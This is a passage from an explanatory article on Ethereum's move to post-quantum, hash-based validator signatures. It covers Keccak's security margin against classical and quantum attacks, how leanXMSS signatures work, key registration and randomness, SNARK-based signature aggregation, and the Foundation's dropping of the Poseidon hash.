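The figure of 2¹²⁸ also understates the attacker's work, because each quantum step requires computing Keccak on error-corrected qubits. Michele Mosca, who proposed the migration test, and five colleagues estimated in 2016 that a preimage search on SHA3-256 would take about 2¹⁶⁶ logical-qubit-cycles, a measure of how many logical qubits the machine must maintain and for how long. That number is nearly 300 billion times 2¹²⁸. Splitting the search among many machines helps less than it would with an ordinary search, since a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten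 times faster than one.

The Brassard-Høyer-Tapp algorithm first stores about 2⁸⁵ fingerprints, then uses Grover's method to look for another message whose fingerprint matches one of them. The quantum computer must consult the whole store in superposition, and nobody knows how to build such a memory near that size. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that an attacker with that much hardware would do better to run an ordinary collision search on it. This 85-bit attack is therefore a much weaker threat than the rumoured 85-bit attack on elliptic curves, which would run on ordinary computers.

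### How far published attacks reach

These figures assume that Keccak has no weakness of its own. As with AES, researchers test that on versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | Rounds reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, SHA3-256 | 5 of 24 | Practical; researchers have found real examples |
| Collisions, SHA3-256, with a quantum computer | 6 of 24 | About 2¹⁰³ |
| Preimages, Keccak-256 | 3 of 24 | Practical |
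| Preimages, Keccak-256 | 4 of 24 | 2²¹⁴ |
| Preimages, some SHA-3 functions | 5 of 24 | Theoretical |

*Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) still lists five rounds as the limit for ordinary collision attacks on SHA3-256. The quantum attack on six rounds takes fewer steps than an ordinary collision search but more than Brassard-Høyer-Tapp, so it counts as progress only if the comparison includes memory use. *Practical Preimage Attacks on 3-Round Keccak-256* (Lin, He and Yu, 2025) made preimage attacks on three rounds practical. *Preimage Attacks on up to 5 Rounds of SHA-3 Using Internal Differentials* (Zhang, Hou and Liu, 2025) covers the most rounds of any preimage attack in the table.

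Many of the preimage attacks choose messages for which chi behaves linearly during the first two or three rounds. Keeping each further round linear uses up more of the freedom to choose the message, until none remains. The results listed in Keccak Team's *Third-party cryptanalysis* show that attacks have been slow to reach more rounds, going from practical collisions on four rounds of Keccak-256 in 2012 to the quantum attack on six rounds in 2022.

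An attack that Bernstein described in 2010 goes further, reaching eight rounds, but it reduces the work by a factor of only 1.4 and needs 2⁵⁰⁸ bits of memory, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Another result covers all 24 rounds, distinguishing the permutation from a random one in about 2¹⁵⁷⁵ steps, but *Unaligned Rebound Attack* notes that such properties seem very hard to use against the hash function itself.

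Keccak's designers think 24 rounds are more than it needs. The Keccak Team has published faster versions with 12 rounds, which became an internet specification in October 2025, and argues that few other schemes would stay secure with half their rounds. They have an obvious interest in promoting their own design, but the published attacks support them. If they are right, Ethereum is running about twice as many rounds as it needs. The Foundation accepts the extra computation because it wants a security margin so wide that, as Danga quotes it, "breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis".

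The margin is based on known techniques, so it can't rule out an unknown one that reaches further. AI might also improve the known ones. Progress on collisions had stalled at five rounds because finding good patterns of differences took too much searching, and the 2022 attack got further by automating that search. An AI system that searched better could plausibly gain another round or two, but threatening all 24 would probably take a new idea.

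### Keccak, SHA-256 and BLAKE3

Ethereum's clients already contain SHA-256 (also called SHA2-256), so the argument about avoiding new assumptions applies to it almost as strongly as to Keccak-256. SHA-256 also runs faster on ordinary processors. The choice between them has to depend on their security margins and how much scrutiny each has received.

| | SHA-256 | Keccak-256 | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
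| First published | 2001 | 2008 | 2020 |
| Length | 64 steps | 24 rounds | 7 rounds |
| Practical collisions | 31 steps | 5 rounds | Few published attacks of any kind |
| Already in Ethereum's clients | Yes | Yes | No |

*Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 31 steps as the practical limit for SHA-256. Theoretical attacks published this year reach 37 steps for collisions and 45 for preimages. A Keccak round does much more than a SHA-256 step, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but attackers have covered a much larger share of SHA-256's steps than of Keccak's rounds. The advance to 37 steps was the first of its kind in twelve years, which shows that attacks can improve after a long period without progress.

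Researchers have studied SHA-256 for seven years longer than Keccak, and Bitcoin has given people a strong financial reason to attack it. But SHA-256 resembles SHA-1, and NIST ran the competition that Keccak won partly to have an alternative if SHA-1's weaknesses turned out to affect its successors. The Keccak Team counts more published papers of cryptanalysis on Keccak than on any other unbroken hash function. The number of papers is a poor measure of their quality, but it suggests that Keccak isn't unbroken just because researchers have neglected it.

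BLAKE3 was a serious candidate because it takes much less computation to prove inside a SNARK. Danga reports that the Foundation's researchers rejected it because it has had little cryptanalysis and uses only seven rounds. That is slightly harsh, because BLAKE3 descends from a finalist in NIST's competition and some research on its relatives carries over. But its immediate predecessor, BLAKE2s, has ten rounds, so BLAKE3's designers gave up part of the security margin for speed.

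### The case for lattices

Lattice signatures are smaller than general-purpose hash-based ones. The table shows the smallest standard version of each scheme. For comparison, it also includes ECDSA and Falcon, a lattice scheme that NIST has selected for standardisation.

| Scheme | Type | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curve | 64 bytes | 33 bytes |
| Falcon-512 | Lattice | 666 bytes | 897 bytes |
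| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes |

The difference matters on a blockchain because every node has to receive and check these bytes. In October the venture capital firm a16z crypto urged Ethereum to adopt lattices instead of relying only on hashes. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* reports the firm's argument that merging hash-based signatures would depend heavily on recursive SNARKs, proofs that check other proofs. The firm thought this would add complexity and new security risks.

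That objection is strong because auditors and AI systems have found so many flaws in proof software this year. Lattices wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because lattice signatures also don't add together as neatly as BLS signatures, but their algebra gives designers more ways to combine them.

Lattices also have wider support. Two of the three post-quantum standards NIST completed in 2024 use them. Backing from the large technology companies in Anthropic's statement of 2 December should bring well-tested libraries and faster hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI also said the standards rely on different mathematics from the systems their models weakened.

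But much of the internet's demand for lattices comes from key exchange, in which two strangers agree on a secret key in public so that they can send each other private messages. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that no key exchange method that uses a hash function only as a black box can be secure against a determined attacker. Browsers and messaging apps therefore need some kind of algebra. Ethereum mostly needs signatures and commitments, which hashes can provide. The third NIST standard, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built only from hashes, so choosing hashes is consistent with accepted practice.

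Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of the digital currency Zcash, replied to a16z crypto that the mathematical structure of lattices could become a target for increasingly capable AI systems. He also runs StarkWare, whose products use hash-based proofs, so he isn't a neutral judge. Still, an attack had already broken HAWK in July, and Anthropic's new lattice attack came six weeks after the exchange. Buterin supported a middle position, in which Ethereum uses hashes now and users could add lattice signatures to their accounts later if the schemes hold up against AI.

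### How far to trust the hash case

Keccak has structure too. Its rounds are nearly identical, it has only one nonlinear operation, and anyone can run the permutation backwards. Attackers have used all three features. Nobody has proved that Keccak is hard to reverse, and a general proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a long-standing open problem. Cryptographers trust Keccak because attempts to break it have failed, which is also why they came to trust elliptic curves.

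Lattice and elliptic-curve schemes need their algebraic structure to verify signatures, so their designers can't remove it. Keccak's regularities only make it fast and easy to analyse, and hash-based signatures don't rely on them. Designers can add rounds to make these regularities harder to exploit, or replace the hash function, and keep the same signature scheme.

This also reduces, but doesn't remove, the danger of relying on one function for nearly everything. In *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds*, Buterin's emergency plan for a quantum attack works because most wallets derive their private keys by hashing a secret seed, so hashes are the fallback if elliptic curves fail. If Keccak failed, the obvious substitute would be SHA2-256, because its internal design is very different and the clients already contain it, but validators would need another hard fork to switch.

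## How validators would sign using only hashes

Alice's secret in the last section proved her identity once, but a validator has to sign a specific vote every few minutes for years. Ralph Merkle described the basic way to do this with hashes in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and leanXMSS, the scheme planned for Ethereum's validators, descends from it.

### Signing a number

Suppose Alice wants to be able to sign one number between 0 and 3. She picks a random secret *s* and hashes it three times:

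*s* → *H*(*s*) → *H*(*H*(*s*)) → *H*(*H*(*H*(*s*)))

This is a hash chain of length four, with positions 0 to 3. Alice publishes the value at position 3 as her public key. To sign the number 1, she reveals the value at position 1. Bob hashes it twice and checks that the result is her public key. Nobody else can produce that value before she signs, because they would have to run the hash function backwards.

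Unfortunately, anyone who sees the value at position 1 can hash it once to get the value at position 2. Alice's signature on 1 therefore also gives away her signatures on 2 and 3.

Now suppose she wants to sign two digits, each between 0 and 3, and uses a separate chain for each. If she signs (2, 1), a forger can move either chain forward and claim that she signed (3, 1) or (2, 3). The traditional fix is to sign a checksum as well:

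*c* = 6 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The checksum can be anything from 0 to 6, so it takes two more digits in base 4, and two more chains.

| | Message digits | Checksum | Checksum digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice signs | 2, 1 | 3 | 0, 3 |
| A forger wants | 3, 1 | 2 | 0, 2 |

The forger can move the first chain from 2 to 3. But the last chain would have to go from 3 back to 2, which means reversing a hash. Every other forgery also requires reversing a hash, because raising a message digit lowers the checksum.

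In *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum*, Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues call any rule with this property an incomparable encoding. Given any two different valid lists of digits, each must be higher than the other in at least one place, so a forger who can only move forward can never get from one valid list to another.

Instead of using a checksum, Alice could sign only pairs of digits that add up to 3, which are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Changing one of these pairs into another always lowers a digit, so she no longer needs the checksum chains, and her signature shrinks from four values to two. Only 4 of the 16 possible pairs add up to 3, so she hashes her message together with a random number to get the digits, and tries new random numbers until she gets a valid pair, which takes four tries on average. She includes the random number in the signature so that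 Bob can repeat the calculation.

leanXMSS works this way with 46 chains of length eight and a target of 200, according to Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*. Random digits between 0 and 7 would add up to 161 on average, so only about one try in 900 reaches 200. The designers accept the extra work for the signer because a higher target leaves less for everyone else. A verifier has to finish all 46 chains, which takes 46 × 7 − 200 = 122 hashes instead of 161. The number is also the same for every signature, so a malicious validator can't submit one that takes unusually long to check.

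The random number also keeps an attacker from moving a signature from one vote to another. There are about 2¹²⁸ valid lists of digits, so an attacker who knew the random number beforehand could find two votes with the same digits in about 2⁶⁴ tries, get a validator to sign one, and attach the signature to the other. The attacker can't prepare such a pair because the validator picks the number only after seeing the vote.

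### One public key for billions of signatures

Each set of chains can be used for only one signature, and publishing a new public key for every vote would be impractical. A Merkle tree combines many one-time keys into a single short public key.

Suppose Alice has four one-time public keys. She hashes each to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then computes *H*(*a*, *b*) and *H*(*c*, *d*), and hashes those two together to get the root. The root is her lasting public key. When she signs with her third one-time key, she also sends *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). Bob finishes the chains to recover the one-time key, hashes it to get *c*, combines that with *d* and then with *H*(*a*, *b*), and checks that the result matches the root. Doubling the number of one-time keys adds only one hash to each signature.

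This combination of chains and a tree is called XMSS, the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme. An ordinary XMSS signer uses the one-time keys, or leaves, in order and has to remember which one comes next. leanXMSS instead assigns each leaf to one of Ethereum's 12-second slots. A key has 2³² leaves, enough for about 1,632 years. Most will go unused, since under the current rules a validator votes only once every 32 slots.

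General-purpose hash-based schemes such as SPHINCS+ don't require the signer to keep a record, but Coratger and colleagues estimate that they take about ten times as many hashes to verify as schemes that do. Because validators vote on a fixed schedule, Ethereum can use the kind that takes fewer hashes.

Drake and colleagues also proved that a forged signature in this family can pass Bob's checks only if the forger has broken the hash function by finding a collision in the tree or a chain, finding another message that gives the same digits, or moving backwards along a chain. Because a full leanXMSS key has more than a trillion chain positions, and reversing one of them could be enough for a forgery, the proof requires longer fingerprints than a single chain would need.

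### What happens if a validator signs twice

Suppose Alice signs (3, 0) with a pair of chains whose target is 3, and later signs (0, 3) with the same chains. Her signature on (3, 0) reveals the start of the second chain, and her signature on (0, 3) reveals the start of the first chain. Anyone who has seen both signatures can sign any valid pair of numbers in her name.

*EIP-8310* (Shukla, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for storing these keys, calls such reuse catastrophic and says it destroys the key. That seems too strong for validators' votes. Every leaf has its own secrets, so an attacker can forge signatures only for the reused leaf, which is valid for a single slot. Today's rules already penalize a validator who signs two different votes for the same slot.

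The warning applies better to other uses, such as signing by block builders, the specialists who assemble blocks for proposers. Builders may sign many bids without a fixed schedule, so their software would need a counter to choose the next leaf. If a builder restored Monday's backup on Thursday, the counter would return to Monday's position and the software would reuse every leaf it had used since then. A validator restoring the same backup would normally be fine, because Thursday's slots have their own leaves. It would still be at risk if two machines signed for the same slot, or if one machine crashed after signing and signed again for that slot when it restarted.

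The draft standard addresses three habits that are safer with BLS keys:

| Habit | With a BLS key | With a leanXMSS key | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the key file as complete | The file never changes | The record of used leaves changes with every signature | Keep the record in the database that already prevents double votes, and never rely on the copy in the key file |
| Copying the key to another machine | The key stays secure, though conflicting votes still cost money | Both machines may use the same leaf | Let only one machine sign, or give each its own range of leaves |
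| Restoring a backup | The key works as before | An old record may allow reuse | Refuse to sign if the record is missing or has gone backwards |

The software must also save to disk that it has used the leaf before it releases the signature. If the power fails between those steps, the validator misses a vote, which costs very little. If the software released the signature first, the validator could restart after a power failure with no record of a signature already on the network.

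These safeguards exist only in draft. The June version had no reference implementation, and the tests it listed, including one that deliberately crashes the software partway through signing, had yet to be written. Other systems need such safeguards too. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026) is general guidance on records and backups being prepared for the internet's main standards body.

### How large the signatures are

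A BLS signature takes 96 bytes. Coratger and colleagues put a leanXMSS signature at 3,112 bytes, but that figure is for 64 chains, while their own parameter list and the draft key standard both have 46.

| Part of the signature | With 64 chains | With 46 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree (32 fingerprints) | 1,024 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Random number | 28 bytes | 28 bytes |
| One value from each chain | 2,048 bytes | 1,472 bytes |
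| Total | 3,100 bytes | 2,524 bytes |

The published signature size of 3,112 bytes is 12 bytes more than the sum of its listed parts. The smaller total matches the 2.5 KB that Project Eleven gives. Either way, a signature would be roughly 30 times larger than today's.

Ethereum had 898,286 validators in August 2026. If each votes once every 32 slots, about 28,000 sign in each slot. At roughly 3,000 bytes each, their raw signatures would total about 84 MB every 12 seconds. A home connection would have to receive 56 megabits per second continuously to keep up with the votes.

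Published estimates range from far above this to far below it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how many validators sign at once.

| Who signs in one slot | Signature size | Raw signatures |
|---|---|---|
| All of about one million validators | 3,112 bytes | 3.1 GB |
| 28,071, as under the current rules | 3,112 bytes | 87 MB |
| 28,071, as under the current rules | 2,524 bytes | 71 MB |
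| 8,000 to 16,000 | 2,524 bytes | 20 to 40 MB |
| One group of 512 | 2,524 bytes | 1.3 MB |

The figure of about 3 GB comes from Coratger and colleagues and would apply only if every validator signed in every slot. Khovratovich's *Post-quantum aggregatable signatures for the beam chain* gives the range of 8,000 to 16,000 signers, which depends on Orbit, a separate proposal that Ethereum hasn't adopted. Under Orbit, a smaller, rotating set of validators would vote in each slot.

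The last row is closer to what a single machine would have to collect. Validators already send their BLS signatures in groups of about 512 to aggregators, which combine them. Under the new design, aggregators would replace each group's signatures with a SNARK and then merge the SNARKs, so the network would never have to carry all 71 MB. The final proof would be a few hundred kilobytes at most. The plan depends on that compression working, because even 20 MB per slot would be a heavy load for home connections.

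All these sizes predate the choice of Keccak-256 that Danga reported, and the Foundation doesn't appear to have published new ones. Keccak-256 fingerprints also take 32 bytes, so the signatures would stay about the same size if nothing else changed. Designers could shorten the fingerprints. Coratger and colleagues discuss a version small enough to fit in one internet packet, but proving it secure would require treating the hash function as perfectly random. Someone replying to their post preferred the conservative sizes, especially with Poseidon, and the switch to Keccak slightly weakens that objection.

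### Registering the new keys

Ethereum can't switch signature schemes until validators have new keys. The registry that Coratger and colleagues proposed in June would collect those keys before the switch. *Post-Quantum Ethereum* places the registry in an upgrade provisionally named I\*, and the new signatures in a later one called L\*.

Each validator would submit a 52-byte public key, made up of the 32-byte root and a 20-byte random value that goes into every hash. The random value prevents an attacker from working on many validators' keys at once. Nodes would store about 52 MB of public keys for a million validators, only slightly more than with BLS, whose public keys are 48 bytes each.

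The submission would also include one signature made with the new key. Without it, a validator whose key generation had gone wrong might not find out until the network switched over, possibly years later.

Each block would accept at most 16 registrations. If every block were full, all 898,286 validators could register in about eight days, but a last-minute rush could still leave some locked out. If validators with more than a third of the deposited ether hadn't registered in time, the network would stop finalizing blocks. The researchers suggest slightly higher rewards for registering early, followed by growing penalties or forced exits for validators who don't register.

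A validator's owner would prove that the new key belongs to that validator by signing the registration with the withdrawal address or, for the oldest validators, with the current BLS key. Both normally rely on elliptic curves. Someone who broke the curves before validators registered could register keys in their names, which is a good reason to open the registry early, even if the new signatures take much longer to be ready.

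Early registration is less useful if an attacker can later replace the key. The proposal allows replacements because a validator might need to change hash functions or retire a stolen key that would otherwise work for centuries. A reply on the research forum suggests that the withdrawal address should always control replacements. That would also help when the address belongs to a smart contract, which can't produce an ordinary signature but can send a request. If the address belongs to an ordinary account, though, the new key would be only as safe as that account's signature scheme, so the account would also have to move away from elliptic curves.

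In June the researchers also considered having every validator register two or three keys based on different hash functions, because they hadn't yet chosen a single function. Now that they have chosen Keccak, this is less necessary, but a spare SHA-256 key would still be worth having. It would add only 52 bytes per validator, and validators wouldn't have to register again if Keccak failed.

### Replacing the source of randomness

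BLS signatures also help decide who proposes each block. In a process called RANDAO, the proposer signs a message the rules fix in advance, and nodes mix a hash of the signature into a shared random number. Later selections of validators depend on that number.

This works because a BLS key has only one valid signature for each message. The proposer can publish it or give up the block, but can't choose a different one. A leanXMSS signer can produce many valid signatures on the same message by trying different random numbers. A dishonest proposer could generate thousands of signatures, work out which future proposers each one would select, and publish the most profitable one.

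*RANDAO Breaks at L*, a proposal on the research forum, therefore uses a separate hash. A validator would derive a secret *v* from the same seed as the signing key and register a hash of it. If *x* combines the slot number with earlier randomness, the validator's contribution is

*y* = *H*(*v*, *x*)

Each slot has only one correct *y*, and nobody can predict it without knowing *v*. The proposer can't reveal *v*, so each block would carry a proof that the registered secret gives *y*.

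That proof took 81 milliseconds to make and 19 to check on a MacBook Air, which is fast enough. But it takes up 116 KB, compared with 96 bytes for BLS. The measurements used Poseidon, so a Keccak version would have different figures.

Between I\* and L\*, Ethereum would mix in both the BLS and the hash-based contributions, so an attacker who had broken the validators' BLS keys still could not predict the result. This is an outsider's proposal, but the Foundation's test networks are moving in the same direction. EconoTimes' *ethPandaOps Sets Dec. 8 Target for 65,536-Validator Ethereum Devnet* (2026) reports that the next test network would pair leanXMSS with a hash-based random function.

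### What changes for home stakers

For someone who runs a validator at home, most of the extra work comes before the switch. Coratger and colleagues expect key generation to take hours on a modern computer with 8 to 16 cores, which they say must be offline. It should be quicker with Keccak, which ordinary processors compute much faster than Poseidon. Each validator would need its own key.

The secret is a 32-byte seed, which is easy to back up. The working file would grow from about a kilobyte to tens of megabytes because it stores parts of the tree, but those parts aren't secret and the software can rebuild them from the seed. Someone who loses the seed can no longer vote with that key. The deposit shouldn't be lost, though, since whoever controls the withdrawal address can already make the validator exit.

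Validators need no special hardware for daily signing. The main new requirement is that when they change computers, they move the signing record together with the key and make sure the old machine is off before starting the new one. Careful stakers already do this to avoid penalties for double votes.

The tools for this aren't ready. EconoTimes lists two more draft standards, one for deriving the new keys and another for encrypting their seeds. Coratger and colleagues want the wider community to maintain the key generation software, because relying on the Foundation alone to maintain the current deposit tool became a bottleneck.

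Home stakers may also play a smaller part in combining votes. Almost any computer can add BLS signatures together, but making SNARKs takes a powerful one. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) describes a draft in which nodes could choose whether to do this work. One risk, according to the draft, is that the work could become concentrated among operators with stronger hardware.

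## Proving many signatures at once, and the change from Poseidon to Keccak

Aggregators can merge BLS signatures by adding them together, but this doesn't work for hash-based signatures because hash functions don't preserve addition. If *a* and *b* are values from two validators' chains, *H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*) is unrelated to *H*(*a* + *b*), so the sum of two signatures is useless. Each validator also hashes the vote with a different random number, and so reveals values at different positions on its chains.

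According to the Foundation's page *SNARK-Based Aggregation*, no known post-quantum scheme can merge signatures the way BLS does, so aggregators would check the signatures themselves and send out a SNARK proving they are valid.

### What goes in and what comes out

The aggregator would run a program on leanVM, a small virtual machine that produces a proof of whatever it computes. The vote, the slot number and the list of signers' public keys are public inputs, and every node will see them. The signatures are private inputs that only the aggregator needs. The program checks each signature against the validator's public key, just as Bob checked Alice's. The proof that comes out establishes roughly this:

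For every public key in the list, the prover knew a valid signature on this vote for this slot.

A valid signature always exists mathematically, even for a validator who never voted, because every hash chain has a value at every position. The proof therefore has to show that somebody knew the signature.

Nodes don't have to download or check the signatures, but they still need the list of signers because the rules reward validators who vote and penalize those who don't.

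### leanVM and WHIR

Every instruction a virtual machine supports adds equations to its circuit, and developers have to get every equation right. In *lean Ethereum Part 4*, a March 2026 episode of the Zero Knowledge podcast, two of leanVM's developers describe a design with only four basic instructions, modelled on StarkWare's virtual machine Cairo. These instructions add, multiply, read memory at a computed address, and jump to another part of the program. The developers kept the set this small partly to make formal verification easier.

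Hashing with those four instructions alone would be very slow, so leanVM also had two precompiles, which are built-in operations with their own equations. Ivezic writes in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that the November 2025 plan included Poseidon in two sizes as precompiles. The change to Keccak means replacing the Poseidon precompiles.

A fixed circuit for checking signatures would avoid some of the virtual machine's overhead. But leanVM also has to check its own proofs, as described below, and that long procedure is much easier to write as software than as a list of equations.

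leanVM turns its trace, the full list of values in the computation, into a proof with a system called WHIR. Suppose the trace has *N* numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree below *N* passes through them, and the prover evaluates it at 2*N* points instead of *N*. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than *N* points, so changing even one number in the trace changes more than half of the longer list. The prover puts the list into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A verifier can then find cheating by checking a few random positions, which would be hopeless with the original trace if only one number in it were wrong.

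A dishonest prover might publish a list that doesn't come from any such polynomial. WHIR tests for this by combining the values into a shorter list, encoding that list with more redundancy, and checking random positions again. It repeats these steps until the remaining polynomial is small enough to send in full. The Fiat-Shamir transform chooses the positions, so the verifier doesn't have to send them. The process needs only a hash function and ordinary arithmetic, with no elliptic curves or secret setup.

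More redundancy makes the prover do more work, but each check catches more cheating, so the proof needs fewer of them. leanEthereum's *leanVM*, the project's code page, gives these results from May 2026 for an Apple M4 Max laptop:

| List length compared with trace | Signatures proved per second | Proof size, proven security | Proof size if a conjecture holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,319 | 338 KiB | 176 KiB |
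| 4 times | 961 | 228 KiB | 126 KiB |

The conjecture is about how often a random check catches a bad list. When the list is twice as long as the trace, one check is proven to miss a bad list at most about 71% of the time (√½), so 124 bits of security takes around 250 checks. If the conjecture is true, a check misses only half the time and 124 checks are enough, so proofs that rely on it are about half the size. leanVM uses the proven setting by default. That seems wise given the project's concern about AI making mathematical discoveries, since refuting a conjecture could weaken the security of a proof system that relies on it.

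These speeds are for Poseidon and for the smaller kind of signature that fits in one internet packet, with fingerprints of 124 bits.

### Proofs of proofs

At 1,319 signatures a second, one laptop would need 21 seconds to prove the 28,000 votes in a 12-second slot. Collecting them all on one machine would also be difficult. *Post Quantum Signature Aggregation*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, explains that validators are spread across a peer-to-peer network, so different nodes will combine different, overlapping sets of signatures. Someone then has to combine the proofs for those sets.

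leanVM can do this because checking a proof is itself a computation. Suppose Alice has a proof for validators 1 to 500, and Bob has one for validators 400 to 900. Carol can run both proofs through leanVM and get a single proof for validators 1 to 900. If Carol added two BLS signatures covering those groups, she would count validators 400 to 500 twice, and Ethereum's current rules have no way to record that.

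Combining two proofs of 700 signatures each took the M4 Max 0.56 seconds and produced a 194 KiB proof. Combining four took 1.02 seconds and produced a 206 KiB proof. The size barely grows because it depends mainly on the number of random checks, not signatures.

If validators send their votes in groups of 512, a slot has about 55 groups. Each group would take roughly half a second to prove. Merging four proofs at a time would reduce the 55 proofs to 14, then 4, then 1, and take about three more seconds. With enough machines in parallel, the whole process would take under four seconds, plus the time to send proofs between machines.

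*SNARK-Based Aggregation* presents this as restoring the scalability of BLS. That is fair compared with sending 71 MB of raw signatures per slot, but 206 KiB is still about 2,200 times the size of a merged BLS signature.

Folding is a possible shortcut. Carol's node would combine the equations behind two proofs into one set and prove only that set, without checking either proof in full. For example, to show that *x* and *y* are both zero, it could show that *x* + *ry* is zero for a random number *r* picked after *x* and *y* are fixed. Most folding methods also add commitments together, though, which requires algebra that plain hashes don't have. Lattices can provide it, but they would bring back the kind of structure the Foundation wants to avoid. leanVM's published results use full checking.

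Developers have also tried recursive proofs on the fourth test network, where the proofs initially slowed down one team's client. LambdaClass' *ethlambda* describes how that team recovered the lost speed. The team moved the proving into the background and recompiled the software to use more of the processor's instructions, which made it about three times faster. Using the newest instructions helped slightly less, probably because they make that type of processor lower its clock speed.

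### Why Ethereum wanted Poseidon

For most of leanVM's development, its developers expected to need a special hash function. Most SNARKs work over a large prime field, doing arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, while ordinary hash functions work with bits. A processor can compute the exclusive or of two 32-bit words with one instruction, but a circuit over a prime field needs 64 equations to establish that each input bit is 0 or 1, and 32 more for the results. Each bit also takes up a place that could hold a number as large as *p* − 1.

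SHA-256 does this constantly, and one run of its basic step can take tens of thousands of equations. In *Poseidon*, Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues observed that proving hashes was often the part of a proof that took the most computation, and they designed a hash function that uses the prover's own arithmetic.

Poseidon's state is a short list of numbers below *p*. Each round adds constants, raises numbers to a small power such as 3 or 5, and mixes the list by multiplying it by a matrix. Adding and multiplying by constants costs a prover very little. To save more, the rounds in the middle, called partial rounds, raise only one number to the power. A common version has 16 numbers, 8 full rounds and 20 partial ones, so it computes

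8 × 16 + 20 = 148

cubes. Each cube takes two multiplications, which makes about 300 in total, roughly a hundredth of what an ordinary hash might need.

Rollups widely adopted Poseidon after its publication in 2019. In February 2025, Buterin said Ethereum was seriously considering it too, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum considers Poseidon hash to boost zero-knowledge proof efficiency*. Drake's July 2025 plan, lean Ethereum, would have used one hash function in validators' signatures, rollup data and the proofs of Ethereum's transactions.

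But if a prover can describe a function with a few hundred simple equations, so can an attacker. Poseidon was also new, and Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”* says the Foundation began paying people to study it because its security was uncertain.

### Paying people to attack it

The Foundation launched its Poseidon cryptanalysis programme in November 2024. The fund was $500,000, according to a notice published by IACR (2024), the international association of cryptology researchers. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) reports that the budget had passed $1.5 million by May 2026. Khovratovich helped design Poseidon and helps run the programme, but Poseidon's designers took no part in decisions about grants and bounties.

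| Part of the programme | Budget |
|---|---|
| Bounties, 2025 | $130,000 |
| Bounties, 2026 | $150,000 |
| Collision prize | $992,000 |
| Awards for published attacks, 2026 | $90,000 |
| Short research grants, 2026 | Up to $160,000 |

To win the 2025 bounties, researchers had to find inputs for which part of the output was zero, mostly on versions with fewer rounds. They claimed the first within days and had won ten prizes, worth $69,000 in total, by the end of the year, while another $40,000 went unclaimed. The best method, interpolation, reconstructs the polynomial that relates input to output. It stopped working after nine or ten partial rounds because the polynomial's degree became too large.

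Poseidon2, a faster version from 2023, did worse against attacks. In February 2026 two researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack that skips some of its full rounds. The attack removed a large part of the recommended settings' security margin, though it didn't break them, and the programme went back to the original Poseidon.

The weakness came from the matrix. A matrix's branch number *b* is the smallest possible count of changed inputs plus changed outputs when somebody alters the list. If the list has *t* numbers, the best possible value is *t* + 1, because changing one input then changes every output. Khovratovich showed that skipping an even number of rounds *m* requires

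*b* ≤ 4*t*/*m*

With 16 numbers, skipping four rounds requires a branch number of 16 or less. The original Poseidon's matrix has a branch number of 17, so the four-round trick can't work on it. Poseidon2 uses a weaker matrix to save computation. The limit for three rounds is 31, so the theorem doesn't rule out a three-round version of the attack, although nobody had found one by May.

The largest prize was for collisions on the original Poseidon. It paid $32,000 for two inputs whose outputs agreed in three numbers, and doubled for each additional number, up to $512,000 for a full collision of seven. Someone claimed the three-number prize in April 2026. That result isn't very alarming, because each number has about 31 bits, so an attacker who knew nothing about Poseidon's structure could match three of them (about 93 bits) after about 2⁴⁷ tries. Matching all seven would take about 2¹⁰⁸ tries.

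Other attack records improved faster. In early June, the best attack in a contest to find any unexpected algebraic pattern in the output covered six full rounds and seven partial ones. By 27 July, the best attack covered twelve partial rounds. On 31 July, the programme also received a full collision on a variant of Poseidon, but the attacker had chosen its matrix to make the collision possible.

Nobody published a practical break of a recommended version of Poseidon with all its rounds. Ivezic argues that the real difficulty was estimating how much computation a better attack would need. For example, existing estimates for attacks with Gröbner bases, a general method for solving polynomial equations, were so imprecise that the Foundation was still offering grants for a reliable formula. Researchers could not say with much confidence how close the recommended versions had come to failing.

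### Drake drops Poseidon

On 1 August the Foundation paused the collision prize, which it had planned to keep open until January 2029. On 13 August Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum itself and would switch to "SHA or BLAKE". He described the work as an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole. The published budgets for attacking Poseidon total only seven figures, so he must have been counting other work. The Foundation hasn't published an overall figure.

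The attacks on Poseidon didn't force the change to Keccak. Drake said the Foundation had been looking for hash functions that suited SNARKs, when it should have looked for SNARKs that worked well with functions like Keccak. Once those SNARKs existed, Ethereum no longer had to wait years to find out whether Poseidon was safe.

Ethereum could switch from Poseidon to Keccak easily because it had never built Poseidon into its rules. Solana, Starknet and Stellar all offer Poseidon as a built-in function, and in February a critic asked why Ethereum didn't. Buterin replied that the Foundation might have to change Poseidon2 or go back to the original Poseidon. If Ethereum had already adopted one version, every client would have had to keep supporting it after people stopped using it.

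### Proofs that work with bits

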